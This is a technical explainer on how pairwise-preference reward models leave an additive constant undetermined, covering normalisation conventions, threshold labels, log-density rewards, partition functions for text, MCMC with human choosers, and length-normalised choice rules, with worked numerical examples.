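In robotics and games, a reward model usually scores each step, and an agent tries to maximise the total over an episode. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the predicted choice between two clips depended on the difference between their total rewards. If both clips have k steps, adding b to every step's reward adds kb to both totals, so the difference stays the same. Over an episode of T steps, the same constant adds bT, which favours long episodes if b is positive and short ones if b is negative.

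In a maze where every step has a reward of −1 and the episode ends at the exit, the best policy is to leave as quickly as possible. Any two clips of equal length from inside the maze have the same total reward, so comparisons between them would split evenly, and rewards of −1, 0 and 1 per step would fit the data equally well. But with a reward of 0 the agent has no reason to leave, and with a reward of 1 it does best by staying inside forever.

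Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, doesn't solve this. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, a constant b adds b(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) to an episode of T steps, which still depends on T. The constant is harmless only if every episode has the same length or none ever ends. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments, but because the rule for ending an episode can reveal what the task is. In their robotics tasks, they replaced the rule that ended an episode when the robot fell with a penalty that the agent had to learn.

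Comparing clips of different lengths would determine b, because the log-odds would change by b times the difference in length. If annotators prefer a 10-step escape to a 12-step escape 88% of the time, the log-odds are 2, so the reward per step is −1.

The problem mostly doesn't arise for language models because the reward model gives one reward to each complete response, so the constant is added once regardless of length. The problem would return if every token received a separate reward. A constant of 0.01 per token would then give a 500-token response an advantage of 4 over a 100-token one. The same could happen in a conversation where each reply receives a reward, if the model can prolong the conversation.

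### Setting the level by convention

A developer can remove the ambiguity by convention, for example by setting the average reward to zero. This makes the rewards definite, but no observation could show that zero was the wrong choice. Such a convention is enough for an ensemble, whose members only need a common level, but selection across prompts and acceptance thresholds need a level that reflects quality.

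Christiano and colleagues used such a convention, rescaling the learned rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation. They noted that this suited their problem because comparisons leave the position of the reward underdetermined. They also normalised each member of their ensemble separately before averaging. Their agents learned one task at a time, without prompts, so subtracting one mean removed the only free constant.

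For a language model with 40,000 prompts, subtracting one overall mean still leaves 39,999 constants free. Subtracting a separate mean for each prompt fixes them all, but it treats the average response to every prompt as equally good. This assumption is why centring did harm in the *Poolwise* experiments. The result also depends on which responses are used to calculate the mean. Using six responses from one small language model instead of twelve from two models lowered the quality of the selected set by a further 0.03 to 0.09 points.

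The penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used puts zero halfway between the rewards of the two responses in a pair. A pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible answers therefore get rewards around the same level, and only the difference in reward within each pair is informative.

Hong and colleagues use a similar penalty, the square of the average reward across a whole batch of pairs. Raising the rewards for one prompt by 5 and lowering those for another in the same batch by 5 leaves this penalty unchanged. The penalty still exerts some pull on individual prompts, because training mixes them into different batches. With random batches of B pairs, the average penalty is the square of the overall mean reward plus the variance of the pairs' midpoints divided by B, so this pull weakens as batches get larger.

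They introduced the penalty to help the reward model generalise, not to identify the level. They argue that the Bradley–Terry loss makes the network's internal activations vary more and more in size, so that the model fits its training data but generalises poorly, and that the penalty limits this. They report that it improved accuracy by more than 5% on difficult preference tasks. Language models trained with the resulting rewards wrote responses 40% shorter and won 7% more often on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbots. A penalty on the level can evidently affect how well a real network learns.

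### Setting the level with more data

Comparisons between responses to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues studied in simulation, make it possible to estimate the relative reward levels of prompts from data. Linking 40,000 prompts takes at least 39,999 such comparisons, and linking them accurately takes many more because sampling errors accumulate along a chain. A network that shares information between prompts can reduce the number needed. The one constant left for the whole dataset doesn't affect which 30% of responses a developer keeps, but setting an acceptance threshold requires some judgement about single responses.

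Such a judgement can be as simple as whether a response is acceptable. If annotators accept a response with probability σ(r(x, y) − τ), where τ is their threshold, and we set τ to zero, then the reward is the log-odds that an annotator accepts the response. A response that 88% of annotators accept has a reward of 2. Adding 5 would raise the predicted rate to 99.9%, which would not fit the data. Setting the threshold to zero is still a convention, but a reward of zero now has an observable meaning, which is that half of the annotators accept the response. This works only if the standard is the same for every prompt. If annotators are stricter about easy questions than about hard ones, τ depends on x, and the reward again has an unknown constant for each prompt.

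Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use two thresholds, because their reward model has more to determine. It gives each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, which represents disagreement between people. The probability that A beats B is

Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)).

Their first proposition is that adding a constant to r, or multiplying r and s by the same positive number, leaves every such probability unchanged. The same is true with a single unknown noise scale.

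Their second proposition is that two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, fix both r and s. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that people place a response above each threshold, and let z₁ and z₂ be the corresponding points on the standard normal curve, so that Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and that 93.3% of people place a response above the first and 84.1% above the second. Then z₁ is 1.5 and z₂ is 1, so s is 2 and r is 3. The formulas don't use comparisons, so comparisons would be unnecessary if threshold data were unlimited. When the data is limited, they add information about differences in reward.

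Preference datasets rarely include threshold labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them. They scored responses with an existing reward model or a language model acting as a judge, then set the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of the scores. Their reward model's level therefore has the same meaning as the scoring model's level. One set of labels came from a Skywork model, and the Skywork models in the *Poolwise* study learned from pairwise preferences. If this one did too, its training left the levels of different prompts undetermined.

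The reward models were trained on four datasets in which annotators often disagreed. When trained on the smallest, MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model scored 71.7% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The model with r and s but no thresholds scored 73.2%, and the versions with thresholds scored between 78.4% and 82.1%. With half of the threshold labels, the method still beat nearly all the alternatives. The gains were less consistent on a second benchmark, PPE-P, where Bradley–Terry training on MultiPref reached 59.3% and one of the threshold versions reached 58.2%. In reinforcement learning with PPO, the threshold versions kept improving or held steady, while the model without thresholds deteriorated.

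These results are weak evidence that the method finds the right level, because RewardBench compares responses to the same prompt, and neither best-of-n sampling nor PPO's optimum depends on the constant. The improvement may come from the extra information about quality in a strong model's labels. The most direct evidence about the level comes from a simulation with known rewards, in which the method recovered both r and s. A test with real responses would have to pool responses to different prompts and check the selected ones against human ratings.

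## What the constant becomes when the reward is a log-density

An acceptance threshold gives the reward's level a meaning, but only by asking people a further question about single responses. If the reward is the logarithm of a probability, no further question is needed, because probabilities must total one. Dumoulin and colleagues read it this way. They suppose that an annotator's choices reflect a probability distribution over outcomes, p*, which they call the implicit preference distribution, and that

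P(A beats B) = p*(A) / (p*(A) + p*(B)).

This is Luce's rule with probabilities in place of weights. Each prompt has its own distribution, but the notation below omits the prompt.

### A perfectly fitted reward is log p* plus a constant

Their first theorem concerns the comparison loss with unlimited data. Some distribution q generates the pairs that the annotator sees, and the theorem requires q to give every pair of outcomes a positive probability (outcomes that p* rules out don't count). The loss is then at its minimum when exp(r) is proportional to p*, or equivalently when

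r(y) = log p*(y) + C

for some constant C.

Minimising the comparison loss minimises the KL divergence between the annotator's choice probabilities and the predicted ones, averaged over the pairs that q generates. That average is zero only if the prediction is right for every pair. The condition on q matters here because a wrong prediction for a pair that never appears would not increase the loss. Once every pair is predicted correctly, the converse proved earlier for two rewards applies to r and log p*, so they differ by the same amount at every outcome.

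The lemma behind the theorem also requires that no two outcomes have the same log-density, but the proof never uses this requirement. It would exclude the researchers' test case, described below, because a curve with two peaks takes the same value at several points.

### Computing the constant

Since p* totals one, the weights exp(r(y)) = exp(C) · p*(y) total exp(C). C is therefore log Z, the constant that separated rewards from log-probabilities in the first three-response example, and not a further fact about the annotator. Anyone who knows the reward of every outcome, at whatever level, can compute it by adding up the weights. For rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and for the same rewards raised by 3, the sums are:

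| Response | Reward | Weight | Reward + 3 | Weight | Probability in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.389 | 5 | 148.4 | 0.665 |
| B | 1 | 2.718 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.245 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.090 |
| Total | | 11.107 | | 223.1 | 1 |

Raising every reward by 3 multiplies every weight, and so their total Z, by e³, or 20.1. With the original rewards, log Z is 2.408 and the log-probability of A is 2 − 2.408, or −0.408. With the raised rewards, log Z is 5.408 and the log-probability of A is 5 − 5.408, which is also −0.408. Both sets of rewards define the same distribution.

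A function like r, whose exponentials need not sum to one, is an unnormalised log-density. Machine-learning researchers often work with its negative, the energy E. *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (Song and Kingma, 2021) defines an energy-based model as one with density exp(−E(y))/Z. This form is attractive because almost any network that outputs a single number can serve as the energy, whereas a model that must give exact probabilities needs a special structure.

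Z must be finite, but the Bradley–Terry model doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the outcomes are the real numbers and r(y) = y, so annotators tend to prefer larger numbers. Every choice probability is well defined, but Z, the integral of exp(y), is infinite, so no p* corresponds to these choices.

### A test with a simulated annotator

To check the theorem, Dumoulin and colleagues built an artificial annotator with a known p* on the interval from −10 to 10. The distribution has a narrow peak at −2.5 (standard deviation 0.25) with 40% of the probability, and a broad one at 2.5 (standard deviation 1) with the other 60%. The density is about 0.64 at the top of the narrow peak and 0.24 at the top of the broad one. More of the distribution lies around 2.5, but the annotator picks −2.5 over 2.5 about 73% of the time because a comparison depends on the densities at the two points, not on how much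 probability lies near them.

The researchers drew 32,768 pairs of points uniformly at random, simulated a choice for each pair, and trained a network with four hidden layers of 64 units on the comparison loss. They then approximated Z and divided by it. The resulting curve closely follows the true density, including both peaks.

Z is easy to approximate here, for example by evaluating exp(r) at 1,000 evenly spaced points and multiplying the average by 20, the length of the interval. Data is also plentiful, with about 3,300 of the 65,536 points in the pairs falling within two standard deviations of the narrow peak. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find the optimum that the theorem describes, but it doesn't show that people choose according to Luce's rule, because the annotator was built to follow it.

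### Z for text

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, sequences of just 20 tokens. A computer that scored a billion of them per second would need 10^85 seconds to add up their weights, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Averaging over a random sample, as one might on the interval, doesn't help much, because practically every random sequence is gibberish and the few sequences with large weights would never turn up. (Some training objectives estimate Z in less direct ways.)

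Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) faced the same sum in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*. They multiplied an ordinary language model's probabilities by exp(−E), where E is a learned energy for the whole text. This has the same form as the KL-penalised optimum with −E as the reward and β equal to 1. Their vocabulary had 50,096 tokens and they generated 40 at a time, so Z for each opening passage was a sum of about 10^188 terms.

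If responses can be of any length, Z may not be finite. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each extra token multiplies the number of sequences by 50,000, so the sum of the weights converges only if the reward falls, on average, by more than log 50,000, or about 10.8, per extra token. Nothing about reward models ensures this. The Z(x) of the KL-penalised optimum, by contrast, weights each response by its reference probability. These probabilities sum to one, so Z(x) is finite whenever the rewards have an upper limit.

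### What can be done without Z

The ratio of two probabilities, p(A)/p(B), is exp(r(A) − r(B)), which doesn't involve Z. The rewards alone therefore determine how many times more probable one response is than another, and which of several is the most probable. But a reward of 2 could correspond to a probability of 0.665 or of 10^−80, depending on the sum of exp(r) over all the other responses.

Comparing two models also requires their normalising constants. Suppose model 1 gives A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and model 2 gives them 3, 4 and 5. Model 2 has the higher reward for A, yet its probability for A is 0.090, against 0.665 under model 1. To tell which model makes A more probable, we need the difference between their log Z values. Density models are usually tested by the probability they give to new data, which also can't be computed without log Z. Song and Kingma list easy model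 comparison among the main advantages of models whose probabilities can be computed.

Whether the constants matter depends on how we combine the two models. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, point out that a product of two densities, once rescaled, does not depend on their normalising constants. In the example, the rewards add up to 5 for each of the three responses, so the product gives each a probability of one third. Multiplying the actual probabilities and rescaling gives the same result.

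A mixture does depend on the normalisation constants, because it draws from each model a chosen share of the time. An equal mixture of models 1 and 2 should give A, B and C probabilities of 0.378, 0.245 and 0.378. If we add the raw weights instead, we get 0.117, 0.245 and 0.638, because model 2's weights total 223.1 and model 1's total 11.107, which gives model 2 a 95% share. This distortion can occur even without an arbitrary shift. Dai and Du plot two densities whose lowest energies are both zero, and adding the weights gives the broader one a share of 0.72 instead of 0.5.

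Someone who only wants samples from the mixture doesn't need the constants, because they can toss a coin to pick a model and then sample from it. Multiplying the mixture by a third density makes the constants necessary again.

### Sampling with a Markov chain

Sampling from a single density is possible without Z too. The standard method is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which produces a random sequence of outcomes, each depending only on the one before. At each step the algorithm proposes a change to the current outcome and either accepts it or stays put. If a move from A to B is as likely to be proposed as a move from B to A, one valid choice, known as Barker's rule, is to accept the move from A to B with probability

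p(B) / (p(A) + p(B)).

Z cancels from this fraction, so the rule can use unnormalised weights instead of probabilities. To see why the rule works, suppose the current outcomes of many chains are distributed according to p. The share that moves from A to B in one step is p(A), times the chance of proposing B, times p(B)/(p(A) + p(B)). Swapping A and B leaves this expression unchanged, so as many chains move from B to A as from A to B, and the distribution doesn't change. For example, if A, B and a third response have probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and each step is equally likely to propose either of the other two responses, 8.9% of the chains move from A to B at each step and 8.9% move back. As long as the proposals can eventually reach every outcome, a chain started anywhere will settle into these proportions.

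Most software instead uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which always accepts a move to a more probable outcome. *A fresh take on 'Barker dynamics' for MCMC* (2020) explains that this rule is preferred because it moves more often for the same proposals, which makes averages over a long chain more precise. If two outcomes are equally probable, Metropolis–Hastings always accepts the move, while Barker's rule accepts it half the time.

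Sampling text takes a lot of computation with either rule. Some of the most efficient proposals follow the gradient of the energy, which doesn't exist for a sequence of discrete tokens. Gibbs sampling redraws one token at a time, but Deng and colleagues note that each redraw would require running the network once for every word in the vocabulary. Revising every token once in one of their 40-token passages would take two million runs. They instead drew a batch of candidates from the ordinary language model and picked one with probability proportional to exp(−E). This method also doesn't require Z, but it is exact only in the limit of infinitely many candidates.

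### Letting a person accept or reject

Barker's acceptance rule has the same form as Luce's choice rule. So if a person chooses between A and B with probabilities proportional to p*(A) and p*(B), we can run MCMC by showing them the current outcome and a proposed one, and keeping whichever they pick. The chain produces samples from p* without anyone fitting a reward or computing Z. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (Sanborn and Griffiths, 2007) introduced this method to study how people represent categories.

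In their task, a participant sees two objects, A and B, and says which one comes from a given category. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is the right answer is p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)), where p is the distribution of objects in the category. This assumes that neither object was favoured in advance and that both are about equally likely to have come from outside the category. The method also assumes that people match probabilities, picking an object 70% of the time if it has a 70% chance of being right, even though picking it every time would give the most correct answers.

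Real choices may lie somewhere in between, so Sanborn and Griffiths also considered a rule that replaces p(A) and p(B) with p(A)^γ and p(B)^γ, where γ is one divided by the noise scale b. The chain then samples from a distribution proportional to p^γ, which peaks where p does but has the wrong spread. Requiring probabilities to sum to one does not determine γ, because p^γ can be normalised too.

The researchers tested the method on a category they had taught the participants. Participants learned to distinguish farmed fish, whose heights followed a normal distribution, from ocean fish, whose heights were spread evenly. Four groups learned different farm distributions, with a mean of 3.66 or 4.72 cm and a standard deviation of 1.3 or 3.1 mm. Each participant then made choices for three interleaved chains that started at different heights, and the researchers pooled the last 60 states of each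 chain.

The chains recovered the means well. People who had learned a wider distribution produced more varied samples, although this difference was much less clear (t = 2.01, against 7.36 for the means). The samples tended to be more spread out than the learned distributions. Sanborn and Griffiths suggest that people may have misperceived heights slightly, or that γ was below one. With a γ of 0.5, a standard deviation of 3.1 mm would come out as 4.4 mm. The results cover 40 of the 50 people recruited. The researchers excluded eight because their chains never crossed. This is a reasonable sign that a chain has not settled, but the exclusion may also have removed people who did not choose as the method assumes.

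In a second experiment, one participant chose between stick figures with nine adjustable dimensions. Chains for giraffes, horses, cats and dogs started from the same three figures and ended in different regions, and the average figure for each region looked like the right animal. A category like "giraffe" fills a tiny part of such a space, so most randomly chosen pairs would contain nothing like a giraffe, whereas most of a chain's comparisons fall where the probability is high.

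In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) put AI models in the participant's place. A model is shown two generated images that differ along one of ten sliders and picks the one that better fits a description such as "trustworthy". They tested four models on 23 descriptions, with ten chains of 2,000 choices for each model and description. Because the two images always differ along a single slider, the Bradley–Terry model has to hold only for such pairs. They report both familiar biases and others that direct questions did not reveal. The spread of the images is harder to interpret than their typical features. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time has a very large γ, so its chain will stay close to a few favoured images even if the model would also rate many others as trustworthy.

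### Whether p* is a good policy

In the fish experiment, p* has a meaning apart from the choices, because the researchers set the distribution and taught it to the participants. An annotator who says which of two chatbot responses is better has not been taught a distribution. Calling p* a preference distribution therefore assumes that the annotator has one in mind, which the choices alone cannot show, because any weights with a finite total can be rescaled into probabilities.

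Using p* as a policy, so that a language model produces each response with probability p*, requires a further assumption. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) assumes separately that annotators choose in proportion to some p* and that p* has a known connection to the ideal language model. Its guarantees about learning that model depend on the second assumption. Dumoulin and colleagues also say it is not obvious that p* is a good policy.

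A response can win almost every comparison and still have a low probability under p*. Suppose a prompt has one excellent response with a reward of 5 and 10,000 poor ones with a reward of 0. Annotators prefer the excellent response to any given poor one 99.3% of the time. Each response's weight in p* is the exponential of its reward, so the excellent response has a weight of 148 and the poor ones have a total weight of 10,000. The excellent response therefore has a probability of only 1.5%, and a model that sampled from p* would nearly always write a poor one.

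The imbalance is far greater for text. Suppose that 10^30 of the 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens are sensible replies to a prompt. For p* to give them even half of the probability, a sensible reply would need about 10^64 times the weight of a typical piece of gibberish, which is a reward gap of 147. Annotators would then pick the gibberish once in 10^64 comparisons. No dataset could distinguish that gap from a gap of 50, yet with a gap of 50 practically all of the probability would go to gibberish.

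Dumoulin and colleagues ask how their experiments could steer a language model with only 32,768 simulated comparisons, when a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10^224 sequences of 50 tokens. They suggest that natural language occupies a small part of the space of sequences and that the pretrained model already draws its pairs from that part. They also suggest that comparisons can push a model in the right direction without determining p*, provided that something keeps the model close to where it started. In RLHF, the KL penalty does this. Gibberish has almost no probability under the reference model, so a modest gap in reward is enough to keep it rare.

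## How a normalised model fixes the constant

When annotators follow Luce's rule, a perfectly fitted reward equals log p* plus a constant, but for text the sum that would give the constant has far too many terms. Dumoulin and colleagues avoid the sum by using the language model's own log-probability as the reward:

r(y) = log π(y).

The predicted probability that A beats B is then π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). The developer trains π on the comparison loss, with no separate reward model.

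### Why the constant must be zero

Suppose that π fits the choices perfectly and that the comparisons cover every response. By the earlier theorem, log π and log p* differ by a constant c:

log π(y) = log p*(y) + c for every response y.

Taking exponentials gives π(y) = e^c · p*(y). Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = e^c, because the probabilities in π and p* each total one. The constant c is therefore zero, and π = p*. For continuous outcomes, an integral replaces the sum.

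Comparisons leave the reward's additive constant undetermined, and requiring the probabilities to sum to one fixes it. This requirement comes from the assumption that the annotators' choices reflect a probability distribution, not from the choices themselves.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, used log π as the reward in an early method called Inclusive Learning From Human Feedback (ILHF). They tried it on a single prompt with two possible responses of one token each. The model started with probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23, and the target was 2/3 and 1/3. ILHF reached the target, but reinforcement learning with a KL penalty did not, whatever the strength of the penalty. The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and renormalises. Because the more popular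 response has the higher reward, this always pushes the other response below 0.23, when it should rise to 1/3.

### The one shift that normalises a reward

On a finite set of responses, every reward has exactly one shifted version whose exponentials total one. Subtracting k from every reward multiplies the total weight Z by e^(−k). As k increases, the new total falls steadily from arbitrarily large values towards zero, so it equals one at a single point, k = log Z. Subtracting that amount gives

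log p(y) = r(y) − log Σ exp(r(y′)),

where the sum runs over all responses y′. This operation is the log-softmax, and its exponential, which turns rewards into probabilities, is the softmax. Shifting the rewards doesn't change the result.

Programmers use this invariance because a computer cannot store a number as large as exp(1000) in the usual formats. According to *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025), practical softmax code first subtracts the largest input from every input, so that no exponential exceeds one. For rewards of 1002, 1001 and 1000, the code adds 1, 0.368 and 0.135 to get 1.503, takes the logarithm, which is 0.408, and adds back 1002 to get log Z. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) derives bounds on the rounding error of this procedure.

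If there were only a few possible responses, a developer could train an ordinary reward model and apply the log-softmax afterwards. The comparison loss would be the same, since the log-softmax shifts every reward by the same constant. With text, computing Z, the sum over all responses, is infeasible even once. A developer who wanted probabilities throughout training would have to compute it many times, because, as *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) points out, Z changes whenever the parameters do. The model therefore needs a structure that makes its probabilities sum to one without computing Z.

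### One softmax for each token

Almost all language models in wide use have such a structure because they are autoregressive, which means that they write one token at a time, each depending on the prompt and the tokens so far. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes the two parts of the calculation. A network converts the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden representation, and a matrix converts that list into one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole response of T tokens is the product

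π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_(T−1)),

so its logarithm is a sum of T log-softmax values.

If each next-token distribution totals one, the products do too, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) notes. A small example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) makes this easy to check. The vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and every response has two tokens. The first token is a with probability 0.6. The second is a with probability 0.9 if the first was a, and 0.5 if the first was b. The four responses aa, ab, ba and bb have probabilities of 0.54, 0.06, 0.20 and 0.20, which total one. To see why this always works, add up over the last token first:

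0.6 × (0.9 + 0.1) + 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.

Each bracket sums the probabilities of a next-token distribution, so it equals one. The remaining sum is over the first token's probabilities and also equals one. For longer responses, the same step removes one token at a time.

For one of the 40-token passages of Deng and colleagues, an autoregressive model computes the exact log-probability with 40 sums of 50,096 terms each, about two million terms in all, instead of a single sum of about 10^188 terms. Adding 5 to every logit at one position still changes nothing, but the constant cancels in that position's softmax, so it doesn't affect the log-probability that serves as the reward.

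### Responses that never end

Responses usually vary in length, so the vocabulary includes a special token that ends the text. The last-token argument then needs one more condition, because a model might never produce that token. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, give a simple case. At each step the model writes a with probability 0.7, writes b with probability 0.2 or ends with probability 0.1, but once it has written b it writes b forever. Every next-token distribution totals one. The finite texts, however, have a total probability of

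0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.7² × 0.1 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.7) = 1/3,

and the other two thirds belong to texts that never end. If such a model fitted an annotator's choices among finite texts perfectly, summing both sides would give e^c = 1/3, and every probability would be a third of its value under p*.

A model can have some chance of ending at every step and still have a positive probability of never ending. In another of their examples, the probability of ending after t tokens is 1/(e^t + 1). This is never zero, but it falls so fast that the probabilities of all finite texts add up to only about 0.702. If the probabilities of ending are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance that the text is still going after T steps is 1/(T + 1), which shrinks to zero, so the probabilities of the finite texts add up to one. In general, generation ends with probability one exactly when the probabilities of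 ending at each step, given that the text has not ended yet, add up to infinity or one of them equals one.

Du and colleagues prove that Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, meet this condition if they have a fixed number of layers. Their hidden representations stay within a bounded region however long the text becomes, so the probability of ending at each token never falls below some positive number ε. The chance of still writing after T tokens is therefore at most (1 − ε)^T, which tends to zero. But ε could be tiny, so the texts could still be impractically long. Developers normally cap the length, and if texts cut off at the cap count as responses, the probabilities total one with or without the theorem.

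### A wider family of choice rules

Annotators may not follow Luce's rule, so Dumoulin and colleagues extend the argument to a family of rules. They write

P(A beats B) = σ(Ω(A) − Ω(B)), where Ω(y) = f(y) · log p*(y) + g(y),

and f(y) is positive for every response. Luce's rule has f = 1 and g = 0. Setting f to one over the number of tokens makes choices depend on the average log-probability per token, and DPO also belongs to the family, with a g that depends on the reference model.

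Their second theorem covers the case where the model predicts choices with the same f and g as the annotator, but with π in place of p*. If the comparisons cover every response, the loss is at its minimum only when π = p*. At a perfect fit, the two versions of Ω differ by a constant:

f(y) · log π(y) + g(y) = f(y) · log p*(y) + g(y) + c.

The g terms cancel, and dividing by f(y) gives

log(π(y) / p*(y)) = c / f(y).

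The right-hand side can now vary from response to response, so we can't take e^c outside the sum as before. But f is positive, so c/f(y) has the same sign for every response. If c were positive, π would exceed p* for every response that has positive probability under p*, and the probabilities under π would sum to more than one. If c were negative, they would sum to less than one. So c is zero and π equals p*.

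When f varies, normalisation fixes the ratio of the probabilities as well as their overall scale. Suppose there are two responses, A with one token and B with two, and annotators choose by average log-probability per token. They pick each response half the time, so both averages equal some value r, which makes p*(A) = e^r and p*(B) = e^(2r). The comparisons don't determine r, so they leave even the ratio of the two probabilities unknown. Setting r to 0 gives equal weights, and dividing them by their total gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. Setting r to −1 and dividing in the same way gives 0.731 and 0.269. The weights total one without rescaling only when r = −0.481, which gives probabilities of 0.618 and 0.382.

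### When the model assumes the wrong rule

Suppose the annotator's rule has functions f* and g*, while the model assumes f and g. A perfect fit now means

log π(y) = (f*(y) · log p*(y) + g*(y) − g(y) + c) / f(y).

On a finite set, some value of c always makes the right-hand side a normalised log-probability. The model can therefore predict every choice correctly and have probabilities that sum to one, yet differ from p*. This difference can't be detected from the loss or the sum.

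A developer can also create such a mismatch on purpose. Dumoulin and colleagues show that if annotators follow Luce's rule but the developer assumes f = 1/α and g = (1 − 1/α) · log π_ref, the trained model's distribution is proportional to π_ref^(1−α) · p*^α, a weighted geometric average of the reference model and p*. For example, if the reference probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, p* is 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and α = 0.5, the trained model has probabilities of 0.43, 0.32 and 0.25. In their one-dimensional test, the trained density closely matched this formula.

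Accidental mismatches are the worrying ones, and the simplest is in the noise scale. *Beyond RLHF* assumes that annotators choose between responses in proportion to p*^γ, so f* = γ. A model fitted with Luce's rule, where f = 1, then learns a distribution proportional to p*^γ rather than p*. If γ = 2, every gap in reward doubles, and probabilities of (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) become (0.867, 0.117, 0.016).

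*Beyond RLHF* treats γ as a setting the developer chooses, usually between 0 and 1. Its first theorem bounds the KL divergence of the learned model from p* by a quantity proportional to 1/(γ²n), where n is the number of comparisons. A smaller γ makes choices closer to coin flips, and halving γ quadruples the number of comparisons needed for the same bound. The theorem assumes γ is known. If the true value is γ but the developer assumes γ′, more data brings the model closer to a distribution proportional to p*^(γ/γ′).

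### Why sampling temperature does not repair the exponent

A developer who later learned the right noise scale might hope to correct the model without retraining it. Most language models have a temperature setting, τ, that raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose training produced the two-token model above, with probabilities 0.54, 0.06, 0.20 and 0.20, but the annotators were twice as noisy as the developer assumed. Then p* is proportional to the square of these probabilities, which suggests a temperature of one half.

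If we square the four probabilities and divide by the sum of the squares, 0.3752, responses that begin with b have a combined probability of 0.213. Sampling at a temperature of one half gives them 0.308, because it squares and rescales the first-token probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, without regard to what follows. Squaring whole responses lowers the share of those that begin with b further, because their probability is split evenly between two continuations, while most of the probability after a goes to aa.

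*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that low-temperature sampling does not in general produce a power of the original distribution π, and *Power-SMC* (2026) traces the difference to normalisation. Temperature sampling normalises at every token, whereas the power distribution is normalised once, over complete responses. Its normalisation constant is Σ π(y)^α, where α is the desired power, which is again a sum over every possible response.

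These papers sharpen language models to improve their reasoning, not to correct for annotators' noise, but the same sum arises, and they propose approximate samplers that avoid computing it. However, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that existing samplers fail to sample the power distribution accurately with realistic amounts of computing. *Sharpen Without Search* instead trains the model further, so that its next-token probabilities take the likely continuations into account. For preference learning, putting the right γ into the loss from the start is much easier, if that value is known.

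### The effect of length

A text's log-probability is a sum of terms that are zero or negative, so longer texts tend to have lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.1 given the text before it, a 10-token text has a probability of 10^−10 and a 12-token text 10^−12. Under Luce's rule, an annotator would choose the shorter one 99% of the time. Dumoulin and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since people have no reason to prefer short texts just because there are fewer of them. They add that human preference data leans slightly towards longer responses.

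The proposed length-normalised rule sets f to one over the number of tokens. In the example, both texts then get a value of 0.1, so each wins half the time. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) also recommends per-token averages as often more appropriate for comparing responses of different lengths.

Dumoulin and colleagues tested how much the rule matters by training three language models on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a standard collection of text. The "whole" model learned from texts of fewer than 50 tokens, the "short" model from texts of up to 20, and the "long" model from texts of 30 to 50. Each model then served as the p* of a simulated annotator. The annotators compared texts written by the "whole" model. The researchers sorted these texts into short (up to 20 tokens), medium (21 to 29) and long (30 or more).

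| Annotator's p* | Choice rule | Short over medium | Short over long | Medium over long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Luce | 0.909 | 0.993 | 0.918 |
| Whole | Length-normalised | 0.404 | 0.362 | 0.455 |
| Short | Luce | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Short | Length-normalised | 0.954 | 1.000 | 0.978 |
| Long | Luce | 0.919 | 0.973 | 0.787 |
| Long | Length-normalised | 0.249 | 0.053 | 0.158 |

The "whole" model prefers short texts to long ones with probability 0.993 under Luce's rule and 0.362 under the length-normalised rule. The difference is larger for the "long" model, which learned only from texts of at least 30 tokens and mostly writes texts of that length. It picks a short text over a long one 97% of the time under Luce's rule and 5% of the time under the length-normalised rule. The second figure is much closer to what we would expect from an annotator who likes long texts.

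The opposite error occurs when a model learns from people. Suppose annotators don't care about length and the model assumes Luce's rule. A perfect fit then gives equally good texts the same probability, whether they have 10 tokens or 50. There are vastly more sensible texts of 50 tokens than of 10, so the model gives nearly all of the probability to long texts.

The table shows that the two rules make very different predictions from the same p*, but all of its annotators are language models, so it can't show which rule people follow. Choices alone can't settle this either, because any win rates that fit one rule also fit the other with a different p*. Deciding between the rules takes evidence about p* other than choices, such as the texts that annotators would write themselves.

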